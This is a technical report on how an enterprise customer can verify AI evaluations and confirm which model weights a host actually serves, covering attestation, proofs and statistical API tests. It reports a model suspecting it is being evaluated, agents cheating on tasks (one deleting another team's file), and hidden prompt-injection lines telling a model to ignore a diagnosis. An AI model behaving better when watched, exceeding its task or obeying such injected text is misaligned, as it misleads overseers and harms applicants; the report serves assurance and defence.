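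The AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independence, AEF-1, has gaps too. It checks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the producer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that this misses recent jobs and pending offers. The journal PNAS, by contrast, asks its authors about the previous 48 months. In one assessment of Anthropic, the checklist recorded "No" even though an evaluator was in talks with the company about a job. The evaluators weren't hiding the talks, which Bak-Coleman found through METR's own disclosures, but a customer that read only the checklist would have missed them.

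Better access and funding wouldn't stop models from suspecting that they are being tested. In one UK AI Security Institute evaluation, reported in December 2026, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the results will overstate how well it normally behaves. Evaluators who can read the model's raw reasoning have some chance of noticing such suspicion, but customers usually can't read that reasoning. The insurer can at least test the model with real application forms, with names removed, and the same prompts as in live use.

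Tests can also become too easy. METR measures the length of tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. The Decoder reported that these measurements are unreliable above 16 hours, and that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to reach that range.

### Evidence that is already public

Customers can get some independent results for free. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), most public safety data had previously come from the producers' own evaluations.

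*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one example, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. With only 25 scenarios, the difference between Astra and Sol probably means nothing, but the difference between Astra and Hydrogen is large enough to affect a purchase.

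The insurer would learn more from the tracker's benchmark on indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a document the model reads. Applicants supply some of the documents Halden 3 reads, and a dishonest applicant could hide a line telling the model to ignore a diagnosis. Building a good set of these attacks takes specialists. Gray Swan collects attacks through public competitions and has paid more than $1 million in prizes, an amount few insurers would spend on this.

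Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that producers can't train on them. This makes the scores more trustworthy in one way, but it also prevents customers from judging whether the items resemble their own work.

### Whether to repeat the producer's tests

At a Stanford workshop, Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence objected that AI companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. This is the best reason for customers to repeat the tests. Repeating them can also expose a bad supplier, as happened when Zhang and colleagues put the same medical exam questions to Google and to unofficial resellers.

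But customers can't repeat the tests where a producer's bias would do the most damage, because those need the version without safeguards. An outside evaluator can repeat the other tests once on behalf of all customers. A customer whose score differs from the published one also has to work out why, and the 30-point gap on ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the harness alone can change a score. Even an exact repeat of the producer's tests wouldn't show that Halden 3 can assess an insurance application. NIST, in its outline of a proposed standard on AI testing, bases the choice of tests on an organisation's purpose and its stage in the AI lifecycle, which is another reason for producers and customers to run different tests.

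If the insurer tested only its own use, however, it could not tell whether it had received a weaker model from the first day, because its own cases have no published score to compare the results with.

The best compromise is to spend nearly the whole budget on the insurer's own cases and to repeat one public test, at the published settings, before signing. A hundred medical exam questions would be enough to catch the substitution of a much weaker model. If the true score is 84%, chance will usually move the result by no more than seven points either way, so a score like the resellers' 37% would be unmistakable. Detecting a fall to 80% would take about 700 questions, which is rarely worth it at this stage. Detecting drift after signing is a separate task that requires repeating the test regularly.

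### The insurer's acceptance test

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose ten members include the EU, Britain and the United States, has published guidance for outside evaluators that customers can also use. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to define what they are measuring in advance, test under conditions close to real use, and calculate how many test cases they need.

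Suppose the insurer defines a serious error as one that would change the decision or the price if the underwriter missed it. It draws 300 insurance applications at random from the past year, runs them through its finished software, and has experienced underwriters grade the drafts. At 20 minutes a case and $50 an hour, the grading costs $5,000. The underwriters find no serious errors.

The true rate may still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of seeing no serious errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

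p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

The bound is approximately 3/n, which gives 1%. At 50,000 applications a year, the insurer could therefore find no serious errors in its 300 cases and still have almost 500 a year in the drafts, before the underwriters check them. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many the underwriters catch, which the insurer should measure separately. To lower the bound to 0.1%, or about 50 errors a year, the insurer would need roughly 3,000 cases without a serious error. One serious error in the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

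The calculation has four main assumptions:

- The 300 cases are a random sample of the applications that the model will see. If only 30 of them contain scanned laboratory tables, a known weakness of Halden 3, then a clean result on those 30 gives an upper bound of about 9.5% for such applications. The insurer should add more of them and report them separately.
- The cases are independent. Five applications from one family, or 50 from the same clinic with the same form, provide less information than their number suggests.
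- The graders notice every serious error. If they miss one in five, the bound rises from about 1% to about 1.25%. NAAIMES recommends checking automated graders against human judgements on a representative sample.
- Nobody adjusted the prompts to do well on these cases. If the insurer finds an error, rewrites the prompt and reruns the same 300 until the result is clean, the bound no longer holds. It needs one set of cases for development and another for the final test.

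A different calculation applies when the host retires the model and the insurer has to decide whether the next version is good enough. Now it counts all errors, including minor ones. Suppose the old version gets 95% of drafts right and the insurer wants to detect a fall to 90%. If each version sees a separate random sample of n cases, then

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

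where p₁ = 0.95, p₂ = 0.90 and p̄ is their average, 0.925. This gives about 435 cases per version, or 870 in total. The 1.96 sets a 5% significance level, which means that if accuracy hadn't changed, the test would wrongly report a change 5% of the time. The 0.842 sets the power at 80%, so the test would still miss a real fall of this size one time in five. With 300 cases per version, it would miss it more than one time in three. An insurer that cares only about a fall, and not about an improvement, could use a one-sided test and manage with about 343 per version.

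The insurer can often use fewer cases by giving both versions the same ones. It then compares the number of cases that only the old version got right with the number that only the new version got right, using McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results. If the two versions made unrelated mistakes, the insurer would still need about 438 cases, but successive versions of a model will probably get many of the same cases wrong. Suppose only the old version is right on 6% of cases, and only the new version is right on 1%. Accuracy still falls by five points, but about 218 shared cases are now enough, and the underwriters have to work out the right answer to each case only once.

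The original 300 cases would therefore be enough for this comparison if the insurer kept them private and didn't use them to adjust its prompts. The insurer should save the old version's drafts along with the grades, because nobody can produce those drafts again after the host retires that version.

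## Asking the host to prove which weights it serves

The insurer's 300 test cases show how the service performed on the days when the insurer ran them, while the producer's published results describe a particular file of weights. To connect the two, the insurer needs evidence that the host has loaded that file, and only the host's machines can produce that evidence. In principle, a chain of signed statements can link the weights to the insurer's request.

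### From the producer's file to the customer's request

Let h be the hash of Halden 3's weights. The full chain has five links:

1. The producer hashes the weights and signs a statement that Halden 3, version of 10 March 2026, has the hash h.
2. An evaluator tests the model and signs a statement that the weights with hash h got certain results under certain conditions.
3. The host starts its serving software in a trusted execution environment, an area of the machine that the operator can't read or alter. The hardware records a hash of that software, m, known as its measurement. The software then loads the weights and hashes them.
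4. The customer sends a random number, n, that it has never used before. The hardware signs a report containing m, n and the hash of the loaded weights, h′.
5. The customer checks the signature against the chip maker's public key. It also checks that n is its own number, that m matches the published measurement, and that h′ = h.

As a first step, a producer can easily sign its model with Sigstore, which is free. Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties the producer's key to its identity, and records the signature in a public log that only accepts additions. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) explain in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* that the log lets users confirm they are getting the same version as everyone else. It also lets the producer spot signatures it didn't make. The paper covers downloadable models, but a producer could log the hash of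 a closed model without releasing the weights. Persuading producers to sign may be harder, since fewer than 2% of models on Hugging Face used an earlier signing option there.

The second link depends on the evaluator's access, because an evaluator who reaches the model only through an API can't calculate the hash and has to take the producer's word for it. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes running the evaluation in protected hardware, which would hash the weights, run a benchmark and sign the hash and the score together. The weights would stay secret, and anyone could check that the test had run on them. Imamura's prototype only ran a security scanner on a Python script, so it doesn't show that the method is ready for large models. Imamura advises customers to specify which tests they require, to keep producers from showing only their good results.

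In the third link, the customer must trust the serving software as well as the chip. The hardware measures the software, but the software hashes the weights, so a program written to deceive could report h while loading other weights. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that attestation proves which code is running, not that the code is harmless. The measurement m is useful only if someone has audited the source code and others can rebuild it and get the same m.

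The system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the weights once at startup and reuses the result. This is sensible, because hashing hundreds of gigabytes for every request would take far too long. But the auditor then also has to check that the software can't swap the weights after hashing them.

The random number in the fourth link stops the host from reusing yesterday's report, but the host could still get a genuine report from one machine and answer from a cheaper one. To prevent that, the report should also contain a public key that the protected machine generated, and the customer should encrypt its requests with that key. Then only that machine can read the medical history and answer the request.

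### Where the chain breaks

**The evaluator tested another checkpoint.** Producers often run tests before they finish training, so the released weights have a different hash from the tested ones. The hashes will also differ if the producer tests a version that it trained further to stop it refusing. The producer should publish the hash of every checkpoint behind a published result, explain how each one relates to the release, and list the tests it repeated on the final weights.

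A host can save a lot of memory by compressing a model's weights, which means storing them less precisely. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 100 gigabytes at 8 bits. Compression may barely affect the answers, but it changes the hash completely, so the customer can't tell from the new hash whether the host has compressed Halden 3 or replaced it with another model. The simplest fix is for the producer to make the compressed versions itself and publish a hash and separate test results for each.

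If the host has to compress the weights, protected hardware could do the compression and sign the hashes of the weights before and after. Imamura describes using the same technique to link source code to the finished program.

A service may offer several models under one name. It may send easy requests to a small model and hard ones to a large one, or run two versions side by side during an update. A report generated at startup doesn't show which model produced a given answer. The producer should publish the hash of every model behind the name and the rules for choosing among them, and the host should attach to each answer the hash of the model that produced it.

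Protected hardware also slows switching between models. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, tested a single Nvidia H100 that had to keep loading different models. Throughput was 45–70% higher without protection, mainly because the protected machine had to encrypt and decrypt each model as it loaded. A host with enough machines could avoid this by keeping every model loaded, and the insurer could avoid it by choosing a pinned version with no routing.

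A hidden prompt, a new safety filter or a lower effort setting can change the answers without changing the hash of the weights. The producer should publish a hash of each of these, and a new hash whenever one changes. It should add random text to a short prompt before hashing it, so that customers can't discover the prompt by hashing likely guesses. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, the signed report also covers the system prompt, the input and the output. A filter on a separate machine would need its own report.

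The producer could put most of these repairs in one signed list. An invented list for Halden 3 might look like this:

| Item | Start of hash | Tests that apply to it |
|---|---|---|
| Halden 3, 16-bit | 7c1e… | Full set |
| Halden 3, 8-bit | a40b… | Medical and refusal tests, repeated |
| Halden 3 Mini, for short requests | 52d9… | Full set |
| Version without refusals, which customers never get | 19f2… | Dangerous capabilities only |
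| Hidden prompt and filter settings, 2 June 2026 | e873… | In use during the 8-bit tests |

The insurer's host is a separate company, so it would have to publish the same information about any prompt or filter it adds. None of this reveals the weights or the wording of the prompt, and a producer that keeps good internal records could compile its list in an afternoon.

### Attacks on protected hardware

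A customer that relies on remote attestation has to trust the chip maker and the physical security of the machine. Imamura cites the TEE.fail attack, in which researchers extracted signing keys from current protected hardware with equipment costing less than $1,000. Anyone with such a key can forge attestation reports. The attacker needs physical access to the machine's memory connections, which rules out most outsiders but not the host.

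The report is meant to check the host, but the host may be able to forge it. A large cloud company has guarded data centres and a lot to lose, so an insurer can reasonably accept its reports as strong evidence. A small host that owns a few machines and charges unusually little has more to gain from forgery, so customers should give its reports less weight.

Old reports can also stop passing verification. After a serious flaw, the chip maker revokes the affected hardware and software versions. Imamura notes that certificates issued under those versions then fail verification, and that someone has to rerun the audit to replace them, which is impossible if the host has since retired the model. The insurer should check each report when it arrives and keep a dated record of the result, together with the chip maker's certificates. Otherwise, its evidence from 2028 could fail verification in 2031.

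### What protected hardware costs

The most cited overhead figure comes from *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024), which reports less than 7% for most typical queries and almost none for larger models and longer texts.

More recent tests on Hopper chips have been less favourable. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, ran two models on one chip and found that the first word of an answer took 22% longer to arrive on the protected machine for one model and 28% longer for the other. They report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% relative to the slower, protected machine, which are losses of about 15% and 17% relative to the unprotected one.

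Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips can do much better. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a performance loss of 1–3% with well-tuned software and 30–40% with standard software. Most of the difference comes from how the software sends commands to the chip. Each command takes about 12 microseconds longer because it passes through an encrypted channel. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per step, protection made each step take 2.4 times as long, but only 1.04 times as long when the software bundled the commands in advance. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, but they describe the set-up in enough detail for others to repeat the test. They didn't measure the overhead of attestation itself, which could be large if the hardware had to sign a report for every answer.

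At 200 applications a day, the insurer would hardly notice the delay. If a draft took 30 seconds, a 20% delay would add six seconds. The host would be affected more, because it would need more chips to serve the same number of customers.

The main obstacle is that hosts haven't built the feature into the services that enterprises buy. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google and Amazon offer protected hardware to customers who run their own software, but not through their model services, Vertex AI and Bedrock. Anthropic and OpenAI don't document any confidential inference. *Beyond Training* rates the technology as "near-term" and estimates that companies could comply within two or three years if a regulator required it.

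### Fingerprints of the calculation

While a model processes a text, it calculates intermediate numbers called activations, which depend on the weights and the text. A host can keep a compact record of them as a commitment to what it ran. TOPLOC, one such method, produces 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. Someone with the same weights and text can later repeat the calculation in a single pass and compare the result with the record. According to Zhou and colleagues, this comparison detects changes to the model, prompt or precision without flagging harmless differences between machines.

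If each of the insurer's drafts were 1,000 tokens long, a year's fingerprints for 50,000 applications would take up only about 400 megabytes. But the insurer couldn't check them, because checking requires the weights and the full text, including any hidden prompt.

The producer could check the service's drafts, since it has the weights and in this case a separate company runs the model. The insurer wouldn't want to send the producer real medical files, but it could put a few hundred made-up applications through the service and send those with the resulting drafts. An auditor with access to the weights could do the same, and could check a disputed draft years later if someone had kept the old weights.

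### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. Here, the host would prove that it calculated an answer correctly from weights it had committed to earlier, while keeping the weights hidden. The customer wouldn't need to trust the host or a chip maker.

These proofs add a large overhead to inference. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) puts it at thousands of times normal inference for leading systems, or up to 15 minutes for one token from a model with 13 billion parameters. The field is moving quickly, though. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites an earlier system, FlashProve, that handles a 400-billion-parameter model at about 72 times the overhead of normal prompt processing. However, FlashProve proves the answer of an integer approximation of the model, which can differ from the answer of the floating-point version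 that hosts run.

FlashProve-Next, released in November 2026, works with the floating-point version. The host first publishes an identifier that commits it to the weights, the number formats, the hidden prompts and the rule for choosing each token. It then serves the model as usual while recording intermediate values. After each answer, it commits to that record and proves that a random sample of the steps was correct. If a fraction σ of the calculation is wrong, the chance that k random checks all miss it is

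(1 − σ)ᵏ.

With the default settings, σ is one half and each of three groups of steps gets 105 checks, so the chance of missing an error of that size in any one group is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. The number of checks is this high because a dishonest host could keep retrying in private until it drew a sample that missed the error. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts, which would still give the host only about a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of finding such a sample.

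Under the default settings, however, a host could get just under half of the calculation wrong on every answer, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Song chose the threshold to catch cheating that saves a host substantial money, such as switching to a smaller model, which makes nearly every step wrong. That threshold is reasonable for billing disputes but poor for medical assessments, where changing one word can change the decision. Lowering it to 10% would make proofs about 6.6 times as expensive.

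In a lighter mode with 153 checks, proving one answer from a model with 0.6 billion parameters took about 570 seconds, roughly 103 times as long as generating the answer. An ordinary processor verified the proof in 11 seconds. The largest model for which Song proved a full answer had 4 billion parameters, and that proof used only a few checks.

To limit the cost, Song suggests proving about 1% of answers, chosen after the host has committed to all of them, which would roughly double the total computing bill. If the host switched the insurer to another model, there would be about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) that none of the next 300 answers would be audited, so the insurer would probably find out within a day and a half. But if the host replaced only 20 answers, there would be about an 82% chance that none of them would be audited.

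A proof about undisclosed weights does not show that they are the advertised ones, so the customer still needs signed statements about those same weights from the producer and the evaluator.

### Signing each request and response

A customer can get useful evidence with much less overhead if the host signs what it received and what it sent back. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a format for doing this with existing APIs. The customer adds a random number to its request, and the host returns the answer with a signature that covers the number, a hash of the request and a hash of the answer. If the answer arrives in pieces, each hash builds on the previous one, so the customer can detect missing or reordered pieces. Intermediaries that the customer trusts can add signed receipts for any changes they make. The customer can also mark the signature as required, in which case a host that follows the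 format returns an error if it can't sign.

If an applicant sued over a draft from three years earlier, the applicant's lawyer could suggest that the insurer had edited the copy in its own log. With AEX, the host's signature would rule that out, but it wouldn't prove which weights produced the draft or that there was no hidden prompt.

The host already has everything it needs to produce these signatures, and they don't reveal any secrets about the model. Guan has built only a prototype so far. The scheme would work well with remote attestation, because protected hardware could sign the exchange and the hash of the loaded weights together.

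The methods compare as follows:

| Method | What it shows | Whom the customer must trust | Cost | Readiness in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing (Sigstore) | Who signed a file, and that nobody has changed it since | The signer and Sigstore's certificate service | Almost nothing | In use for open models |
| Remote attestation | Which software is running and, if that software reports it, which weights it loaded | The chip maker, whoever audited the software, and the machine's physical security | From about 1% to over 30% of throughput | Hardware available, but few model services offer it |
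| Activation commitments (TOPLOC) | That an answer fits given weights and a given text | Whoever holds the weights and repeats the calculation | 258 bytes per 32 tokens, plus one pass to check | Works on open models |
| Zero-knowledge proofs (FlashProve-Next) | That most of the calculation used the committed weights and prompts | The mathematics and the verification software | About 100 times inference for a very small model | Research |
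| Signed exchanges (AEX) | What the host received and returned | The host, or whoever signs for it | Very little | Prototype |

The best combination for the insurer would be remote attestation with signed exchanges. Zero-knowledge proofs would require less trust, but they are still too slow for a model the size of Halden 3.

### What customers can do without the provider

All five methods need cooperation from the producer or the host. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 defences across 120 studies. Ten of these defences are cryptographic or hardware protections against the provider, and all ten need the same cooperation. Nobody had evaluated any of the ten on a production service.

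Even that count overstates the help available for identifying a model. Eight of the ten are protocols that mainly keep the customer's prompts secret from the provider. Only two of those have run on a model with at least 7 billion parameters, and one of them took about five minutes per token. The other two protections are confidential GPUs and zkLLM, an earlier zero-knowledge system. The literature search ended in June 2026, so it missed FlashProve-Next, but that system needs the provider to publish the commitment and generate the proofs.

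Zhou and colleagues list 20 defences aimed at the provider if statistical methods are included, and customers can deploy six of them on their own. Five disguise sensitive words in prompts, and the sixth is a statistical test of the answers. Only seven of the 120 studies deal with whether a service delivers what the customer bought.

Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of frameworks and laws, including NIST's risk framework, ISO/IEC 42001, the EU's AI Act and Chinese rules on generative AI. Several cover malicious files in the supply chain, but none obliges a provider to let customers check which model answered them or whether they were billed for the right number of tokens. An enterprise that wants such proof has to require it in the contract, and probably has to be a large customer to get it.

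### Cohere's Model Vault

Some producers have started to offer part of the chain. In September 2026, the Canadian company Cohere added confidential computing to Model Vault, a service that gives each customer a dedicated copy of its models. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the confidential version runs on protected processors and Nvidia GPUs and costs no more than the standard one. Cohere says neither its staff nor the cloud company can read the customer's data.

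The service therefore protects customers' data from Cohere and the cloud company. An insurer with medical files would value that protection, but it doesn't prove which model answered. Manoj Govindassamy, who directs model serving at Cohere, said every inference returns an attestation report covering the hardware, the software and the security policies. His description doesn't mention weights. A customer should ask whether the report includes a hash of them, and whether Cohere has published a matching hash for the model it evaluated.

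The customer also needs to know who decides what counts as the right software. Cohere registers its approved measurements with an Intel service, which checks the machine against them at startup. This check would catch an unauthorised change by the cloud company, but not a poor choice that Cohere had approved. Cohere plans to open-source the serving software, which would let outsiders examine it.

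Kerner found it unclear whether verification happens once, when the machine starts, or for every request. A check at startup may be enough for privacy if the software can't change afterwards, but an insurer that had to defend a particular draft would want a report tied to the request that produced it.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

In the same month, OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for producers that let customers run closed models on their own machines. The producer encrypts the weights, and a key service releases the decryption key only to a machine that proves it is running approved software. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique said the manifest "protects the model from the customer" (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

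The process is similar to the chain above, with the producer's side doing the checking. The customer's machine requests a single-use number from the key service and returns a signed report on its hardware and software. If the report matches the manifest, the service encrypts the key so that only that machine can read it. According to Siddique in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, the machine has to keep renewing its permission. If the permission lapses, the machine must stop serving the model and erase the key.

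Customers would benefit too. The manifest identifies the weights, and both the producer and the company that runs the key service sign it. If Halden 3's producer adopted the standard, the insurer could run the closed model on its own machines, control the prompts and filters, and record which manifest it had loaded and when. But it would depend on the key service every day, and a dispute with the producer could stop it from processing applications. The insurer should negotiate a notice period and the right to run the old model again if a court needs it to.

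The public demonstration is limited evidence because it runs the key service and the customer's machine in a single ordinary Python program, with synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 checks in its test suite also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. Passing them shows that the program follows its own rules. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on protected AMD and Intel servers, but a company adopting the standard would still have to test it on the machines it plans to use.

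## Testing a hosted model through its API alone

A customer whose host offers no proof of its weights can still send the service questions and study the answers. This needs no cooperation from the host, and several recent tests cost less than a dollar. But the answers can only show how closely the service resembles a reference, so the customer needs a reference they can trust and has to decide how close a match to accept.

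### What the host owes the customer

Service integrity, as Zhou and colleagues define it, has two conditions. One is the limit ε, described earlier, on how far the service's answers may stray from the contracted model's. The other concerns the bill:

c(S, x) = π(τ(x))

Here c is the amount charged for request x, τ(x) is the number of tokens the service S actually used on it, and π is the published pricing formula. A host that runs the right model but charges for tokens it never generated violates only this condition.

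A single answer can't show a breach. Models usually pick each token at random from a set of probabilities, so one model can answer the same question in different ways, and two models can give the same answer. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked models 30 times each to name a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while GPT-4o's answers were spread over 42, 37 and 57. A customer who paid for GPT-4o and got one 42 would learn almost nothing about which model answered. Ten in a row would be much stronger evidence of a breach. If GPT-4o gives 42 a third of the time (an invented figure), the chance of it giving ten in a row is (1/3)¹⁰, or about 1 in 59,000.

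Similarly, one poor draft from Halden 3 may just be an unlucky sample from the right model, so the insurer has to compare many answers at once.

### Model equality testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as the standard statistical problem of testing whether two samples of answers could have come from the same distribution. The test has five steps.

1. Fix the prompts and settings. Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia for up to 50 tokens.
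2. Send each prompt about ten times to the service and ten times to the reference, which gives 250 answers from each.
3. Score how similar each pair of answers to the same prompt is. A function that does this is called a string kernel. The one they recommend counts the positions at which two answers have the same token: k(y, y′) = Σᵢ 1[yᵢ = y′ᵢ].
4. Combine the scores into the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

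   MMD = (mean k within the reference) + (mean k within the service) − 2 × (mean k between the two)

If the two distributions are the same, answers from different samples are about as similar as answers from the same sample, and the MMD is close to zero.
5. Run a permutation test. Mix all the answers together, split them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculate the MMD. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits with an MMD at least as large as that of the original samples.

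A toy example with one prompt, using words instead of tokens, shows the arithmetic. The reference answers are "red fox ran" and "red fox sat", and the service's answers are "red cat sat" and "old cat sat". Each pair has two words in common. The four comparisons between the pairs give 1, 0, 2 and 1 matches, a mean of 1, so the MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2. The other two ways to split the four answers into pairs both give −1. The real grouping has the largest MMD of the three, which would happen by chance one time in three, so p = 1/3. Two answers from each side are far too few to support an accusation against the service.

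A simpler kernel would count only identical answers, but it does badly with small samples because long answers rarely match word for word.

In simulations with about ten samples per prompt, the test's median power was 77.4%, meaning it caught a typical distortion, such as compressed weights or a hidden watermark in the text, about three times in four. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, a difference few customers would mind.

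Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints from nine companies in the summer of 2024, each offering one of four Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released. At the 1% significance level they used, chance alone would produce less than one such result on average. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the released weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Together.ai passed every test. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded the company. The researchers disclose this and say that Together didn't see the results before publication.

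These endpoints are long out of date, but the audit showed that outsiders could test an endpoint for under a dollar per test. It also showed that a different output distribution isn't necessarily worse. On a set of coding problems, the MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in how much accuracy differed between endpoints.

### Open weights: a reference nobody else controls

What a failed test means depends on the reference the API is compared against. With an open-weight model, the customer can produce the reference by downloading the weights and running them, or can pay someone independent to do so. This is the strongest kind of reference because it doesn't depend on the host or on the producer's current service.

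Newer tests are more sensitive, and almost every host fails them. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, a test that requests random numbers and strings and looks for patterns characteristic of each model. In tests of one open-weight model served by several providers, IRIS could tell the providers apart in 14 of 15 pairs.

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, had a similar result with DeepSeek V4 Flash. They used the producer's official API as the reference because it reports the probability of each possible answer. Their test asks 12 questions, each a choice among a few digits with stated odds, and repeats each one 50 times. It then compares the service's frequencies qᵢ with the reference probabilities pᵢ:

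D = Σᵢ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match. The test averages it over the 12 questions and subtracts the small positive amount that sampling noise alone would produce. The official API scored −0.0007 against its own probabilities. Six third-party routes scored between 0.12 and 0.57, and the test rejected all six.

These 600 one-token calls cost about a third of a cent. Smaller differences take more calls to detect. If the reference splits 50:50 between two digits and the service splits 60:40, the divergence is about 0.02. Wu and colleagues calculate that detecting an average divergence of 0.02 with 90% power takes 948 calls, compared with 180 for an average of 0.1.

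An average can hide occasional stretches of high divergence, so Ventor-QTest also collects 20 long answers from each route and scores every token against the reference. DigitalOcean's route had a fairly low average divergence but the largest swings. It also completed only 37% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench, a test of AI agents, compared with 54% for the official API. However, 47 of its 56 failures were timeouts, so the route may simply have been slow. Aliyun's route had by far the highest average divergence but completed 51% of the tasks. Volcengine Ark's route completed 60%, more than the official API.

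Hosts use different chips, software and levels of compression, so a sensitive enough test will tell nearly any two of them apart. The number of hosts that fail is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty, and asking whether a service is identical to the reference isn't very useful. The customer has to choose ε and should base the choice on its own task. The insurer might accept any difference in wording as long as serious errors don't become more common.

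### Resold closed models: the producer's API as the reference

Outsiders can't run a closed model's weights, but a customer that buys the model through another company can often compare that company's service with the producer's own API. If Halden 3's producer sells direct access, the insurer could send the same made-up applications to the producer's API and to the cloud platform it uses. A match would show that the two services behave alike, but not that either runs the weights the producer evaluated.

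The two services may also differ for innocent reasons. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an honest endpoint adds a role prompt, retrieves documents or uses a different temperature (the setting for randomness). Model equality testing raised an alarm in 29 of 30 such trials. These alarms were technically correct, because a hidden prompt does change the distribution of answers, but a customer who took them as evidence of a cheaper model would have wrongly accused an honest host.

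KBF uses questions about obscure numerical facts at the edge of the reference model's knowledge. Suppose a model always gives 1887 as the opening year of a small bridge that opened in 1891. Other models probably won't make the same mistake, and a new role prompt won't usually correct it. Famous facts are useless for this test because every model gets them right, and the reference model's answers about very obscure facts keep changing.

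The test first asks the reference the same questions again to measure how often its answers change. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the answers changed on three of 224 questions, or 1.3%. KBF then takes the 99% upper confidence bound on that rate, about 4.4%, and tests whether the suspect service's mismatch rate is significantly higher. The service fails at 16 mismatches, or about 7%, which leaves an honest host a fair margin.

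KBF caught all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper or in the same price class. It raised no false alarms on the 16 endpoints that served the advertised model, or in the 30 trials with changed prompts and settings. Fang and colleagues designed both the method and the comparison, so an independent repeat would be welcome. An audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67 once the questions have been prepared.

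In the field, KBF flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six resale platforms, although two of the seven were close to the threshold. Six of the flagged endpoints offered Claude models. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices, and the test flagged the cheaper version on five of them and the more expensive version on one. This pattern would be expected if some sellers were cutting costs, but the test can't identify what the cheaper versions were.

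Bruckner's test is even simpler, needing only one-word answers. It asks for a random number, colour, animal and so on in four languages, for a total of 40 combinations, and measures the distance between two sets of answers on a scale from 0 to 1. For 165 models, two halves of the same model's answers were typically 0.14 apart, and answers from different models 0.46 apart. With the distance threshold set so that false alarms and misses were equally common, each happened 7.3% of the time. With eight combinations, or about 120 questions, the rate was 10.6%.

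That is good enough for a quick look at many endpoints, but not for a daily alarm. With a false-alarm rate of 7.3%, the insurer could expect about 27 false alarms a year from daily tests. The distance also depends on who hosts the model. GPT-4 through Microsoft's Azure was 0.39 from GPT-4 through OpenAI's own API. The test doesn't work for models that always reason before they answer, so Bruckner left them out.

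### What the audit of unofficial resellers found

Resale is riskiest when the seller doesn't say where its answers come from. Zhang and colleagues found 17 such services in 187 papers. They started with papers from two 2024 conferences. Of 92 projects that used language model APIs, 21 called at least one unofficial service. Peer-reviewed venues had accepted 116 of the 187 papers, so some published results about a named model may describe a different one.

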